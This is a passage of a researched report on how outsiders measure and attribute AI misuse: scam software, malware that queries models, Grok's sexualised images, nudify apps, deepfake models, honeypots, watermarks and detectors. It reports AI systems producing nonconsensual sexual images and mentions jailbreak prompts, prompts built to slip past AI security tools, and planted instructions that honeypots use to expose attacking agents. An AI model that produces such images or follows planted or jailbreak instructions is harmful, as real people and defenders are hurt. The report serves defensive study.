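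AP found no evidence that any of the companies had broken the law. Its device data can't show which connections, if any, involved an AI model. According to AP's *Methodology for AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused*, the data alone do not establish what a connection was for, and they cover only devices that shared their location.

### Whether scammers used the models on victims

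According to the Associated Press, ChatGPT, along with Gemini, played the most prominent role in the two sets of tools. This fits what C4ADS found about how the makers built the software. Neither the code nor the help pages recorded how often anyone used each model, so this does not show that ChatGPT wrote most of the messages. For example, a scammer using KT could have translated everything through DeepL and never used the roleplay bot.

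Testimony gives investigators more direct evidence of how the software is used. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers took to a compound in Myanmar, told AP that he chatted with more than 100 people in a typical shift while posing as a Singaporean woman. Records he smuggled out showed that he had targeted some 50,000 people in a month. Hardly anyone could target that many people without a great deal of automation, and AP reports that he used software built with American AI models. But investigators cannot tell from the number of targets which messages a model wrote or translated.

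In Reuters' *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025), another former worker, a Kenyan named Okindo, described the use of ChatGPT in a scam aimed at American estate agents. An anti-trafficking group confirmed that he was among several Kenyans freed from compounds in 2025, and his story broadly matched those of about a dozen other forced labourers Reuters interviewed. This evidence supports his account of life in the compound more directly than what he said about ChatGPT.

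AP also asked TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, to look at the tools' customers. TRM found that scammers who had bought the tools took in tens of millions of dollars. This finding ties the buyers to large-scale fraud, which examining the code could not do, but it does not separate the money they made with the AI features from the money they would have made anyway.

A provider can see much more. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that the scam operations it had banned that year mainly used its models to translate, write messages and create social media content. Translation and message-writing were also the main AI functions of KT and SCRM Champion, so scammers probably used those tools in similar ways. In another case, OpenAI read scammers' own communications and estimated that their network may have interacted with hundreds of targets, which is the kind of estimate that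 someone who has only the program can't make.

### Malicious software that calls a model

Researchers have also looked for AI models behind criminal chatbots and inside malware (software designed to damage computers or steal from them). *Malla* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of criminal services built on language models, which the researchers called Mallas. They collected 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums between November 2022 and October 2023, and searched Poe and FlowGPT, two websites where people publish chatbots. They found 212 Mallas, of which 14 were services for sale and 198 were chatbots on the two websites.

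The researchers identified eight models behind these products and recovered 182 prompts designed to get around the models' safety rules. They found that criminals were often reselling existing models with added instructions, or using open-weight models without safety restrictions, although some sellers had presented their products as new AI systems built for crime. The total of 212 Mallas is a poor measure of harm, because most were chatbots on public websites, where publishing one takes little effort and a chatbot may have had hardly any users. The figures are also old, and describe how this market began rather than its present size.

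In July 2025, Ukraine's government computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described a program called LAMEHUG that contacted an AI model during an attack. Hackers had sent it to Ukrainian government bodies in emails that appeared to come from a ministry official. LAMEHUG contained written descriptions of tasks, such as collecting information about the computer. It sent them through the website Hugging Face to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and ran the commands the model returned. The program also copied documents from the victim's folders and sent them to the attackers.

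This identification of the model is much stronger than C4ADS' identification of GPT-4, because CERT-UA found the model's name in the requests that LAMEHUG was built to send rather than relying on a chatbot's answer. The stored descriptions also made the malicious purpose plain. But a model can turn the same description into different commands each time, so an investigator would need records from the victim's computer to know exactly what LAMEHUG did there.

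CERT-UA linked LAMEHUG with medium confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments connect with Russian military intelligence. LAMEHUG's use of Qwen could have contributed little to that judgement, because anyone could use the model through Hugging Face.

In September 2025, SentinelLABS, the research arm of SentinelOne, reported on a search for more programs of this kind. In *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys*, Delamotte, Kamluk and Bernadett-Shapiro (2025) looked through a year of files on VirusTotal, a service where people submit suspicious files for checking. They first searched for access keys, because some AI providers' keys have a recognisable format. They found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys, but most of the files were harmless. Many came from developers who had left a key in their software by mistake.

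The researchers then searched for stored instructions and used a small language model to flag those that looked malicious. One program they found, MalTerminal, used GPT-4 to write either ransomware or code that would give an attacker remote control of a computer. It used an API address that OpenAI retired in November 2023, so it probably dates from before then, which would make it the earliest known malware to use a language model in this way. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had used it in an attack, and it may have been a demonstration or a tool for testing defences.

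An access key alone is poor evidence of misuse, because thousands of legitimate programs contain one. Stored instructions are more informative, but a security tester running a legitimate exercise may write the same ones as an attacker. SentinelLABS could also find only files that someone had submitted to VirusTotal, and only if the developers had left the key or instructions readable, so its search doesn't provide an estimate of how much AI-enabled malware exists.

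The keys can still help a provider stop an attack. SentinelLABS counted 284 different Hugging Face keys in LAMEHUG, presumably spares in case the company blocked some of them. Unlike malware with built-in commands, LAMEHUG had to request its commands from a model, so Hugging Face could have stopped those requests by blocking all the keys.

A later count was also small. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described five families of malware with new AI features, three of which it had seen in real operations. One of those three, FRUITSHELL, only carried stored prompts meant to get it past security tools that use AI, and did not call a model while running. One of the other two was PromptLock, a university prototype that a security company had at first mistaken for criminal ransomware.

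Another of the five, QUIETVAULT, steals passwords and similar credentials, and uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for more. An investigator can read the instructions stored in it, but it needs no access key of its own, so the AI provider would probably trace its requests to the victim's account.

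## Measuring misuse from publicly visible outputs and services

Outsiders have to estimate how often people use a program to do harm, because taking it apart does not show this. They may sample the images a model has produced, count the websites, apps and downloads that serve a harmful purpose, or observe the attackers who connect to a decoy server.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. Users can ask Grok's public account on X to alter a picture in someone else's post, and it posts the result as a public reply. In late December 2025, users began asking it in large numbers to undress women and children in photographs. The requests surged after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December.

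This case was unusually easy to measure. Every image came from a known AI product's account, so researchers did not have to work out whether AI had made it or whose AI it was.

AI Forensics published the first large-scale analysis, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), on 5 January 2026. Bouchaud collected 20,000 images that Grok's account had posted between 25 December and 1 January, without searching for particular content. He used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to classify whether each image showed a person, how old they looked and whether they wore minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini. By this measure, 53% of the images showed people in minimal attire, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and found similar shares, though a sample that small can be off by about ten percentage points by chance.

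About 2% of the images, or some 400, showed someone who looked 18 or younger. Bouchaud reviewed these by hand and found 30 of young women or girls in minimal attire.

To estimate how many sexualised images Grok had produced, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from those the chatbot produced between 29 December and 8 January (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*). CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. According to the security news site Red Hot Cyber, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini first sorted the images, and CCDH's researchers then checked every image of a child by hand to confirm that the person was clearly a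 minor.

CCDH found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample, 101 of which probably showed children. From these counts, it estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including more than 23,000 of children. It also estimated that Grok had produced about 9,900 cartoon-style sexualised images of children.

Conger and colleagues, reporters at the New York Times, used one AI model to find women in 525,000 images from the first week of January and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then reviewed a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 1.8 million (41%) of the 4.4 million images Grok posted between 31 December and 8 January were probably sexualised images of women.

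Neither X nor xAI responded to the newspaper's requests for comment, so there was no company figure to compare with these estimates. Musk had said on 3 January that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. X limited image generation to paying users on 8 or 9 January. About a week later, as regulators in several countries opened investigations, it said it would no longer let anyone use Grok's account to put real people in revealing clothing.

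Sampling also let outsiders check whether X's changes had worked. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reported that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen below 10% by 13 and 14 January. It also found that verified users had requested 22% of the images before X's restriction and nearly all of them afterwards.

### From a sample to a total

CCDH's estimate starts from the share of sexualised images in its sample, p, and the size of the sample, n. If the sample is random, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is approximately

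p ± 1.96√(p(1−p)/n)

If researchers drew many random samples and calculated a 95% confidence interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share.

For all sexualised images, p is 12,995 ÷ 20,000, or 0.64975. The standard error is about 0.0034, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives 0.0066, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 64.3% to 65.6%. CCDH applies the share to a total of 4.6 million images in a table reproduced by the news site The Decoder. The results below use 4.62 million, a slightly more exact total implied by the published estimates.

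| | All sexualised images | Those probably showing children |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the sample | 12,995 | 101 |
| Share of the sample | 65.0% | 0.5% |
| 95% interval for the share | 64.3% to 65.6% | 0.41% to 0.60% |
| Scaled total | 3.00 million | 23,300 |
| 95% interval for the total | 2.97 to 3.03 million | 18,800 to 27,900 |

The interval for all sexualised images extends about 1% either side of the estimate. For images of children, it extends about 19% either side, because that estimate is based on only 101 images. The low end of the interval for children is still close to 19,000 images.

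### Errors the interval leaves out

The formula accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes that every image was equally likely to be sampled and that the researchers classified each one correctly.

Suppose that half of all images are sexualised, but a search tool is twice as likely to return those because they attract more attention. Two thirds of the sample will then be sexualised. Collecting more images the same way will narrow the confidence interval around the wrong figure.

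Estimates of misuse can depend heavily on which posts are examined. The Guardian reported that a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin examined about 500 posts, and nearly three quarters were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, without filtering them by content, and an AI model classed only about a quarter or slightly more as requests for images of any kind. The 500 posts probably came from a narrower search. They are useful for studying how people made such requests, but not for estimating how common those requests were among everything people asked Grok. AI Forensics' own policy brief later described all 50,000 posts as requests for images, which Bouchaud's figures contradict.

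Timing can also bias a sample. Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's picture and 4.4 million in the nine days after. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) cites the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, who counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour over a single day. Extending that rate to eleven days gives about 1.8 million images, but the estimate is unreliable because use changed so quickly during that period.

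Classification errors can be larger than the width of the interval in the table. Red Hot Cyber gives the accuracy of CCDH's model as an F1 score of 95%. This score combines the share of flagged images that belong in the category with the share of images in the category that the model flags. If both rates are 95%, the mistakes cancel out and the total is right. But the score would also be about 95% if the first rate were 91% and the second 99%, and the true number of sexualised images would then be about 2.76 million. If the rates were swapped, it would be about 3.27 million. That range is eight times as wide as the interval.

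The risk is greater for rare categories. If a model wrongly labelled one image in 200 as a sexualised image of a child, it would produce about 100 false cases in a sample of 20,000, roughly as many as the 101 cases CCDH found. CCDH's manual check removes most of these false cases, but it can't recover images the model failed to flag, so the count of 101 may be too low.

Differences in definition affect the estimates even more. The New York Times' 41% and CCDH's 65% differ by far more than chance would explain in samples this large. The newspaper counted only women and aimed to be conservative, while CCDH included men and children and treated swimwear as revealing. Definitions and dates may also explain why the 30 images of young women and girls that Bouchaud found made up 0.15% of one sample, while the 101 images of children that CCDH found made up 0.5% of another.

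None of these figures is a direct count of misuse. CCDH did not assess whether people had consented to the edits, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, and some users may have asked for pictures of themselves. But Bouchaud found that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies, and that in nearly all of those someone else had written the original post. This finding covers all kinds of requests, but it suggests that people editing their own photographs account for little of the total.

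Image counts also don't measure the number of offenders. *Grok’d*, by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a British nonprofit, attributes a substantial proportion of the abuse in data from 7 January to a few prolific accounts.

### Counting "nudify" sites and apps

"Nudify" services use AI to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Their outputs are usually private, so researchers count the services and their visitors instead.

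Murphy (2023), in *‘Nudify’ apps that use AI to undress women in photos are soaring*, reported that 24 million people had visited nudify websites in September 2023, according to Graphika, a company that analyses social networks. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported in *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* that ten of the top sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. In *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), ISD, a think tank that studies online harms, found 181 websites that together had more than 40 million unique visitors a month, including 9 million to the most popular site.

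These figures do not establish growth from 24 million to 40 million, because the groups compiled different lists of sites. ISD's most popular site alone had nearly as many visitors as Indicator's ten sites had visits, and one visitor can make several visits. Differences in the lists or in how the groups estimated traffic seem at least as likely to explain this as very fast growth in the months between the two studies. Indicator's 4% figure is better evidence of a trend because it covers sites that Indicator was already tracking.

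Advertisements are another public sign of misuse. Indicator found that Meta had run at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 nudify tools on Facebook and Instagram since 10 September 2025.

Investigators can test apps directly. For *Broken Promises*, a report published in January 2026, the American watchdog group Tech Transparency Project searched the Apple and Google app stores for terms such as "nudify" and tested dozens of apps. It uploaded AI-generated pictures of fictional women, so the tests harmed no real person. The group found 64 apps that could show a woman naked or in minimal clothing, of which 55 were in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, with 38 in both. After the group and the broadcaster CNBC contacted the companies, Google removed 31 apps. Apple said it had removed 28, although the group counted 27.

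The analytics firm AppMagic estimated that the apps had drawn 705 million downloads and earned $117 million. Many of the apps also swap faces for jokes or make dance videos, so someone who downloads one may never use it to undress anyone in an image. The download figure therefore measures access to such tools.

In April 2026, Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* followed with a more systematic test. The group entered seven search terms in each store from new accounts and tested the first ten results for each term. Apple's results included 46 different apps, 18 of which could undress women. Google's included 49, of which 20 could. Because the search terms included "deepnude" and "undress", these shares of about 40% reflect what someone looking for such an app would find and are little guide to the stores as a whole. AppMagic's totals showed fewer downloads than before (483 million)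 but more revenue ($122 million). The set of apps had changed, so neither difference shows a change in the market.

The test also linked another developer's app to Grok. The group found that Grok's own app blocked attempts to undress women in uploaded photographs, but an app called Uncensored AI produced a topless picture. Uncensored AI displayed a notice that xAI might process users' images, and its developer confirmed that it used Grok. He said he had not known Grok could produce such extreme content. Outsiders could therefore establish that a provider's model was still producing these images through someone else's software, but not how many it produced.

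Academic researchers found a higher share in a narrower category of apps. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used* describes a working paper in which researchers from Cornell and Georgetown universities tested 155 face-swapping apps by hand. They found 109, or 70%, could make nonconsensual nudes, and another 16 refused only some of their attempts. Like the Tech Transparency Project's tests, the study measured what the apps could do, not what customers did with them.

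### Counting downloadable deepfake models

People often publish modified versions of open-weight image models, and the sites that host them display names, descriptions and download counts.

In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute counted models built to imitate particular people. They collected data on every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models. They found 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. One user had uploaded 975 of them. Some of the models imitated little-known people, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

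The researchers also examined 15,349 variants of the Stable Diffusion and Flux model families on Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged from the names and descriptions that 2,083 were meant to imitate identifiable people, 96% of them women. For ethical reasons, they did not generate any images.

This is strong evidence of how available such models were, but weaker evidence of abuse. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models carried the tag "sexy", and fewer than 1% carried "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid such tags, and the true share meant for sexual images is probably higher. Download counts are also a poor measure of how many images were made, since one person might download a model and never use it while another makes thousands of pictures.

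The count also misses models that people share privately. Hawkins and colleagues warned in their press release, *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025), that their results might be "merely the tip of the iceberg". An update to the release on 27 May 2025 welcomed Civitai's commitment to remove all models depicting identifiable people. Their removal would make the count difficult to repeat. If the number on Civitai fell to zero, researchers would not know how many people still had copies or had moved to other sites.

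### Decoy servers

Some misuse leaves nothing for investigators to browse, but they can set up targets for attackers and watch what happens. Security researchers have long done this with honeypots, decoy servers that look vulnerable and record what attackers do. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, adapted honeypots to look for AI agents, systems in which a model takes a series of actions with little human direction.

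In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) placed instructions inside the decoy. A language model may read and obey them, while an ordinary attack program follows its script and ignores them. A curious human might also obey, so the researchers measured how quickly the attacker replied. Their own test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds, faster than a person could read and type. Reworr and Volkov called an attacker a potential agent if it followed the instructions, and a confirmed agent if it also replied quickly.

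In about three months, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* recorded eight potential agents among 8,130,731 attempts to interact with its decoys. By December 2025, its online dashboard listed 16.6 million interactions, 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones. The 14 cases came from only seven internet addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 attackers. The latest count, from early 2026, is more than 21 million connection attempts, still with 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones (Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2026).

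With so few cases, each classification matters. Reworr and Volkov describe one potential agent that followed the planted instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, and they think it was probably a human. Speed alone doesn't identify an AI either, because most ordinary attack programs also responded within 1.7 seconds. A confirmed case therefore has to both follow the instructions and respond quickly. In *Hunting for AI Hackers*, a separate account, Reworr acknowledged that advanced agents might have escaped notice and said the team still planned to measure the method's accuracy.

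Missed agents are probably the bigger problem. An agent that ignored the planted text would have looked like any other automated attack. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, note that developers increasingly train agents to resist such instructions, and that agents can learn to recognise decoys. The number of potential agents did not rise between December 2025 and early 2026, which could mean either that few agents attacked or that newer ones went undetected.

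The decoys also attracted mostly attackers looking for easy targets. Attackers who have already chosen their victims have no reason to visit a decoy server. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state used its Claude Code agent against about 30 organisations. Palisade's figures support the conclusion that AI agents were rare among the attackers its servers could recognise, but they can't show how rare AI-driven hacking was overall.

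### Misuse that leaves no public output

Outsiders can best estimate the scale of misuse when it happens publicly, in large numbers, and on a service that makes the source clear. Grok's account on X met these conditions, but Grok's separate app and website did not. Conger and colleagues found that X's January restrictions did not apply to the app or website, where users could still generate sexual content in private. The fall to below 10% that AI Forensics measured therefore covers only activity on X. Some users may have stopped, while others may have moved to places where nobody could sample their images.

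Outsiders see private misuse mainly when someone boasts about it or shares the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection charity, confirmed in *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) that its analysts had found criminal images apparently made with Grok Imagine, xAI's image tool, after users of a dark web forum claimed to have created such material. Months later, the magazine WIRED found explicit deepfakes of famous women among users' public creations on Grok, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. xAI removed the links. Discoveries like these prove that misuse occurred, but nobody can use them to estimate the total without knowing how many images stayed private.

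Even public posts may be hard to collect if the platform objects. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems, from researching AI-generated sexual images on the platform.

Fraud is harder still to measure, because scammers' messages are private and rarely show whether a model wrote them. Investigators can count advertisements for scam software or complaints from victims, but neither count gives the share of frauds that used AI. Private use of open-weight models is also hard to measure. If someone runs a model at home and sends a fake nude to a few classmates, a public count may include the download, but the image will go uncounted unless a recipient reports it.

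## Identifying the model behind a text, image or voice

The researchers who counted Grok's images knew which company's AI had made them because Grok's own account had posted them. Most outputs reach investigators without that information, so investigators have to work out whether a model made the text, image or recording and, if so, which one. Several kinds of evidence can help, but none identifies the operator.

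| Evidence | What the investigator needs | What it can show | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed provenance data | The original file | Which tool or company signed the file | Tools that add no such data; copying that strips it out |
| Watermark | The output, and access to the right detector | That a particular company's model probably made the output | Models that add no watermark; heavy editing |
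| Statistical traces | The output, and samples from many known generators | Which known generator the output most resembles | Compression and noise; generators missing from the samples |
| Leftover chatbot text | The published text | That a chatbot worked on the text, and sometimes a model's name | Proofreading; a chatbot that misnames itself |
| Comparison of answers | A service that still responds, and a known model to compare it with | Whether the service's answers fit the known model | A service that goes offline or mixes several models |

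### Watermarks and signed records

Signed provenance data is a record attached to a file that describes where the file came from. Under the best-known standard, Content Credentials, the tool that creates the file signs the record cryptographically, so anyone can check whether someone has since altered it. A watermark is part of the content itself. Google's SynthID, for example, changes a generated image in ways that people can't see but a matching detector can find.

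Both methods depend on companies choosing to use them, as Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) point out in *VendorBench-100*, a comparison of image detectors. A valid mark is good evidence of an output's source, but investigators can infer very little from a missing one, especially as an operator can choose a model that adds none. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, warn that labelling schemes could even lead people to trust misleading content because it has no label.

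Anyone can read a signed record with free software, but outsiders usually need the company's permission or app to look for a watermark. Google opened its SynthID Detector to early testers in May 2025, with a waiting list for journalists and researchers. In November 2025 it began letting Gemini app users check images for the watermark. These checks find only SynthID, so an investigator would need another detector for any different watermark. Companies have a reason to restrict access, because people could use a public detector to test whether they had removed a watermark.

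### Tracing the Biden robocall

In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received an automated phone call that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote. NBC News reported that it was nearly impossible to tell which program had made the audio. Within days, Pindrop, which sells tools for detecting voice fraud, named a likely source. Its chief executive described the analysis in *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall* (Balasubramaniyan, 2024).

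Pindrop's software removed silence and noise from a 39-second recording, reduced the sound to phone quality and scored 155 quarter-second segments on a scale from 0 (synthetic) to 1 (authentic). After the first two seconds, the scores stayed below 0.3, Pindrop's threshold for treating a voice as artificial.

To identify the program that had made the voice, Pindrop converted the recording into a "fakeprint", a set of numbers that represents the traces a speech generator leaves behind, and compared it with 122 text-to-speech systems. Pindrop reported a 99% likelihood that the voice came from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, "or a TTS system using similar components".

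That last phrase weakens the conclusion because speech systems often share components. Balasubramaniyan also doesn't explain how Pindrop calculated the 99% or how often its method identified the wrong system in tests.

Bloomberg reporters describe their own attempt in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs … to ban account* (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024). They used ElevenLabs' public classifier, which is meant to recognise the company's own audio. It gave a 2% likelihood that ElevenLabs' technology had produced the recording, but 84% for a version that Pindrop had cleaned. A moderator on ElevenLabs' support channel had indicated that the classifier worked only on the raw file, and the investigators had only recordings of the phone call. Nobody could tell from the two scores alone whether the cleaning had uncovered ElevenLabs' traces or had accidentally made the recording resemble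 them.

Siwei Lyu, a deepfake specialist at the University at Buffalo, also concluded that ElevenLabs' software had probably made the recording. But he used ElevenLabs' classifier, which Pindrop had used to check its own result, so the two findings were not fully independent.

ElevenLabs learned of Pindrop's findings that week. Murphy and colleagues cite one anonymous person familiar with the matter, who said the company traced the recording to a user and suspended the account. In public, ElevenLabs said that it could not comment on specific incidents and that it took misuse extremely seriously. If that person is right, the suspension is stronger evidence than Pindrop's 99%, since ElevenLabs could consult its own records.

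A confession by Steve Kramer, a political consultant whom US regulators later fined, soon supported the finding. He admitted hiring a New Orleans street magician to make the audio. According to Biometric Update, an identity technology news site, Kramer claimed that making it with ElevenLabs had taken less than half an hour.

Pindrop was right, but one correct answer doesn't show how often its method works. Not everyone could have repeated its success with the tools then available. *AI-generated audio deepfakes are increasing* (Tuquero, March 2024) reported that only one of four detection tools tried on the robocall flagged it as probably AI-generated. ElevenLabs had introduced a "no-go voices" policy against cloning political candidates' voices, but 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* reported that the company's software would still clone Biden's.

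### Voice attribution since the robocall

Newer methods can distinguish many more voice generators, at least in clean recordings. In *Anchoring the Unknown*, Neamtu, Mihalache and colleagues (2026) trained a system on synthetic speech in 51 languages. It named the right source for 99.76% of test clips from 110 known types of generator, with versions of the same generator grouped together. When the researchers treated 120 generators separately, accuracy was 98.23%.

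Because a fixed list of generators can't include future ones, Neamtu and colleagues also designed their system to flag clips from generators not on its list. With a threshold meant to catch 95% of those clips, it wrongly flagged about 2% of clips from listed generators. This lets an investigator avoid naming the wrong generator, but it doesn't identify the unlisted one.

The same group then tried to identify generators that were not in the training data. In *Towards Zero-Shot Attribution of Synthetic Speech via Audio-Text Contrastive Retrieval* (2026), their system matched each recording against written descriptions of how different generators work. A correct first guess scored 1, a correct second guess a half, a correct third guess a third, and so on. The average score for unfamiliar generators was 0.584. Wrong guesses often shared a component with the true generator, so they could still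 narrow the search. Pindrop's phrase "similar components" would describe many of these results.

Investigators can also test whether two recordings came from the same generator without identifying it. *Forensic Similarity for Speech Deepfakes* (2025) describes this as more practical than retraining a classifier for every new system. A match could help connect two fraudulent calls, but it would not show that one gang made both, because thousands of unrelated customers may use the same generator.

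Compression remains a serious problem. Shi (2026), in *Clean Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Provenance Robustness*, measured the effect of compressing a recording before analysis, as phone networks and messaging apps do. One system scored 98 out of 100 on clean speech but lost 53.5 points under the harshest MP3 setting, even though it had at most five generators to choose from. On a second collection of recordings, it lost 70.3 points. A smaller version of the method from *Anchoring the Unknown* lost up to 63 points.

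Some milder compression settings barely lowered the score, and the drop varied from one system to another. An investigator therefore can't adjust a score from clean recordings by subtracting a standard amount. The investigator needs to test the method on known samples compressed the same way as the suspect recording, which is difficult if nobody knows how the recording reached the victim.

### A propaganda site that named its model

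DC Weekly looked like an American news site, but its journalists were fictional and it belonged to a Russian influence operation. Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub and the BBC exposed it in December 2023. *Generative propaganda*, a 2025 study in PNAS Nexus by Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, used the site to measure how much AI had helped its operators.

The site's operators published articles without removing text that revealed the use of AI. One article stated, "This article has been generated using OpenAI's GPT-3 language model." Others contained notes about the instructions the model had followed, such as taking a cynical tone towards the US government or favouring Republicans. Some included scores for a story's importance, which suggests that the operators also used AI to choose what to publish.

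These notes are very strong evidence that a language model worked on the articles. They are weaker evidence of which model it was, because chatbots can misname themselves. OpenAI had already released GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by then, so "GPT-3" may have been a loose description of a later model. Only a few articles contained such notes, and a site that proofread its articles would have left none. Videos can also contain signs of AI, as did those from a network that Citizen Lab found calling for revolt in Iran.

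The first of the notes appeared on 20 September 2023. Until then, the site had copied articles almost word for word, mostly from The Gateway Pundit, a partisan American site, and the Russian state broadcaster RT. From that date the wording was new, but the researchers could still match many articles to a source published the same day with the same facts, quotations and pictures. They had collected a nearly complete record of the site before its exposure, and compared 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

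| Measure | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per day, relative to the busier period before AI | 1 | 2.4 |
| Variety of topics within articles (entropy, higher means more varied) | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Persuasiveness | Slightly higher | No statistically significant difference |
| Credibility of the site | About the same | About the same |

The site had published less in the two months before the switch. Wack and colleagues left those months out of the main comparison. Including them would have exaggerated the growth. Variety rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55%, though they describe it as almost a doubling.

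To measure persuasiveness, the researchers showed American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after it. They analysed responses from 880 people, who rated how far they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the website. People who read an article from either period agreed with its main claim more than people who had not read it. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

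This is good evidence that the site could publish much more without an obvious loss of quality, but weaker evidence that AI alone caused the increase. The operators changed their sources at the same time, and Wack and colleagues acknowledge that other things may have changed inside the operation. The survey used only ten articles from each period, so it can't rule out a modest difference in persuasiveness. It also measured agreement immediately after reading, not whether the site changed anyone's vote.

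### Detector scores in the laboratory and in real use

Few operators leave a model's name in their work, so investigators often turn to automatic detectors. Researchers commonly rate these by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen genuine item. A detector with an AUC of 1 separates fakes from genuine items perfectly, and one with an AUC of 0.5 does no better than guessing.

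*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on material that people had flagged as possibly fake in 2024. Much of it came from TrueMedia.org, a free checking service used by journalists and fact-checkers. For each kind of material, the table compares three open-source detectors with the best commercial one.

| Material | Open-source AUC, laboratory | Open-source AUC, real use | Best commercial accuracy, real use | Fakes the commercial detector missed |
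|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.94 to 0.99 | 0.52 to 0.56 | 82% | 29% |
| Voices | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.43 to 0.58 | 89% | 16% |
| Videos | 0.87 to 0.96 | 0.50 to 0.63 | 78% | 23% |

The result for commercial voice detectors may be too favourable, because the labels depended partly on the kind of tool being tested. When the researchers could not tell from a recording's source whether it was real, they labelled it fake only if they could hear signs of AI and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

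Later studies found similar gaps. Lin and colleagues tested detectors on 232 political images and 173 political videos from social media. The best university or government detector had an AUC of about 0.75 for images and 0.74 for videos, and paid tools generally did better. *AuViRe* (2025) presents a video detector whose AUC fell from 0.999 in laboratory tests to 0.755 on social media videos. In *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (2025), Pirogov and Artemev made more than 500,000 fake images with modern tools to imitate real conditions, and fewer than half of the detectors they tried had an AUC above 0.60.

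For voices, *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that heavy compression raised a detector's error score on real-world recordings from about 8 to 25. Lighter compression made little difference.

AUC doesn't measure how many fakes a detector catches at a false-alarm rate an investigator can tolerate. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) report that figure for a detector made by their own company, BitMind. With false alarms held to 1%, it caught between 96% and 99.9% of fakes in three laboratory image collections. On *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, it caught 58% of the fake images and 24% of the fake videos.

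The same detector caught at least 96% of fakes in a different set of images from Reddit, Twitter and Facebook, so fakes from real use aren't always hard to detect. The *Deepfake-Eval-2024* items were probably harder because people had submitted them when unsure whether they were real. Investigators also tend to receive doubtful items, so the lower figures are more relevant to them.

Text gives a detector less evidence, particularly when it is short, edited or translated. OpenAI released a text detector in January 2023 that caught 26% of AI-written passages in the company's own tests and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. It withdrew the tool six months later because of low accuracy. Those figures are too old to describe current products, but the results for images, voices and videos are a good reason to distrust a text detector's laboratory score until someone has tested the detector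 on real scams or propaganda.

### When most flagged items are genuine

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if synthetic items are rare. Suppose that 1 item in 200 is synthetic, and that a detector catches 95% of synthetic items and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. An investigator runs it on 20,000 items:

- 100 items are synthetic, and the detector flags 95 of them.
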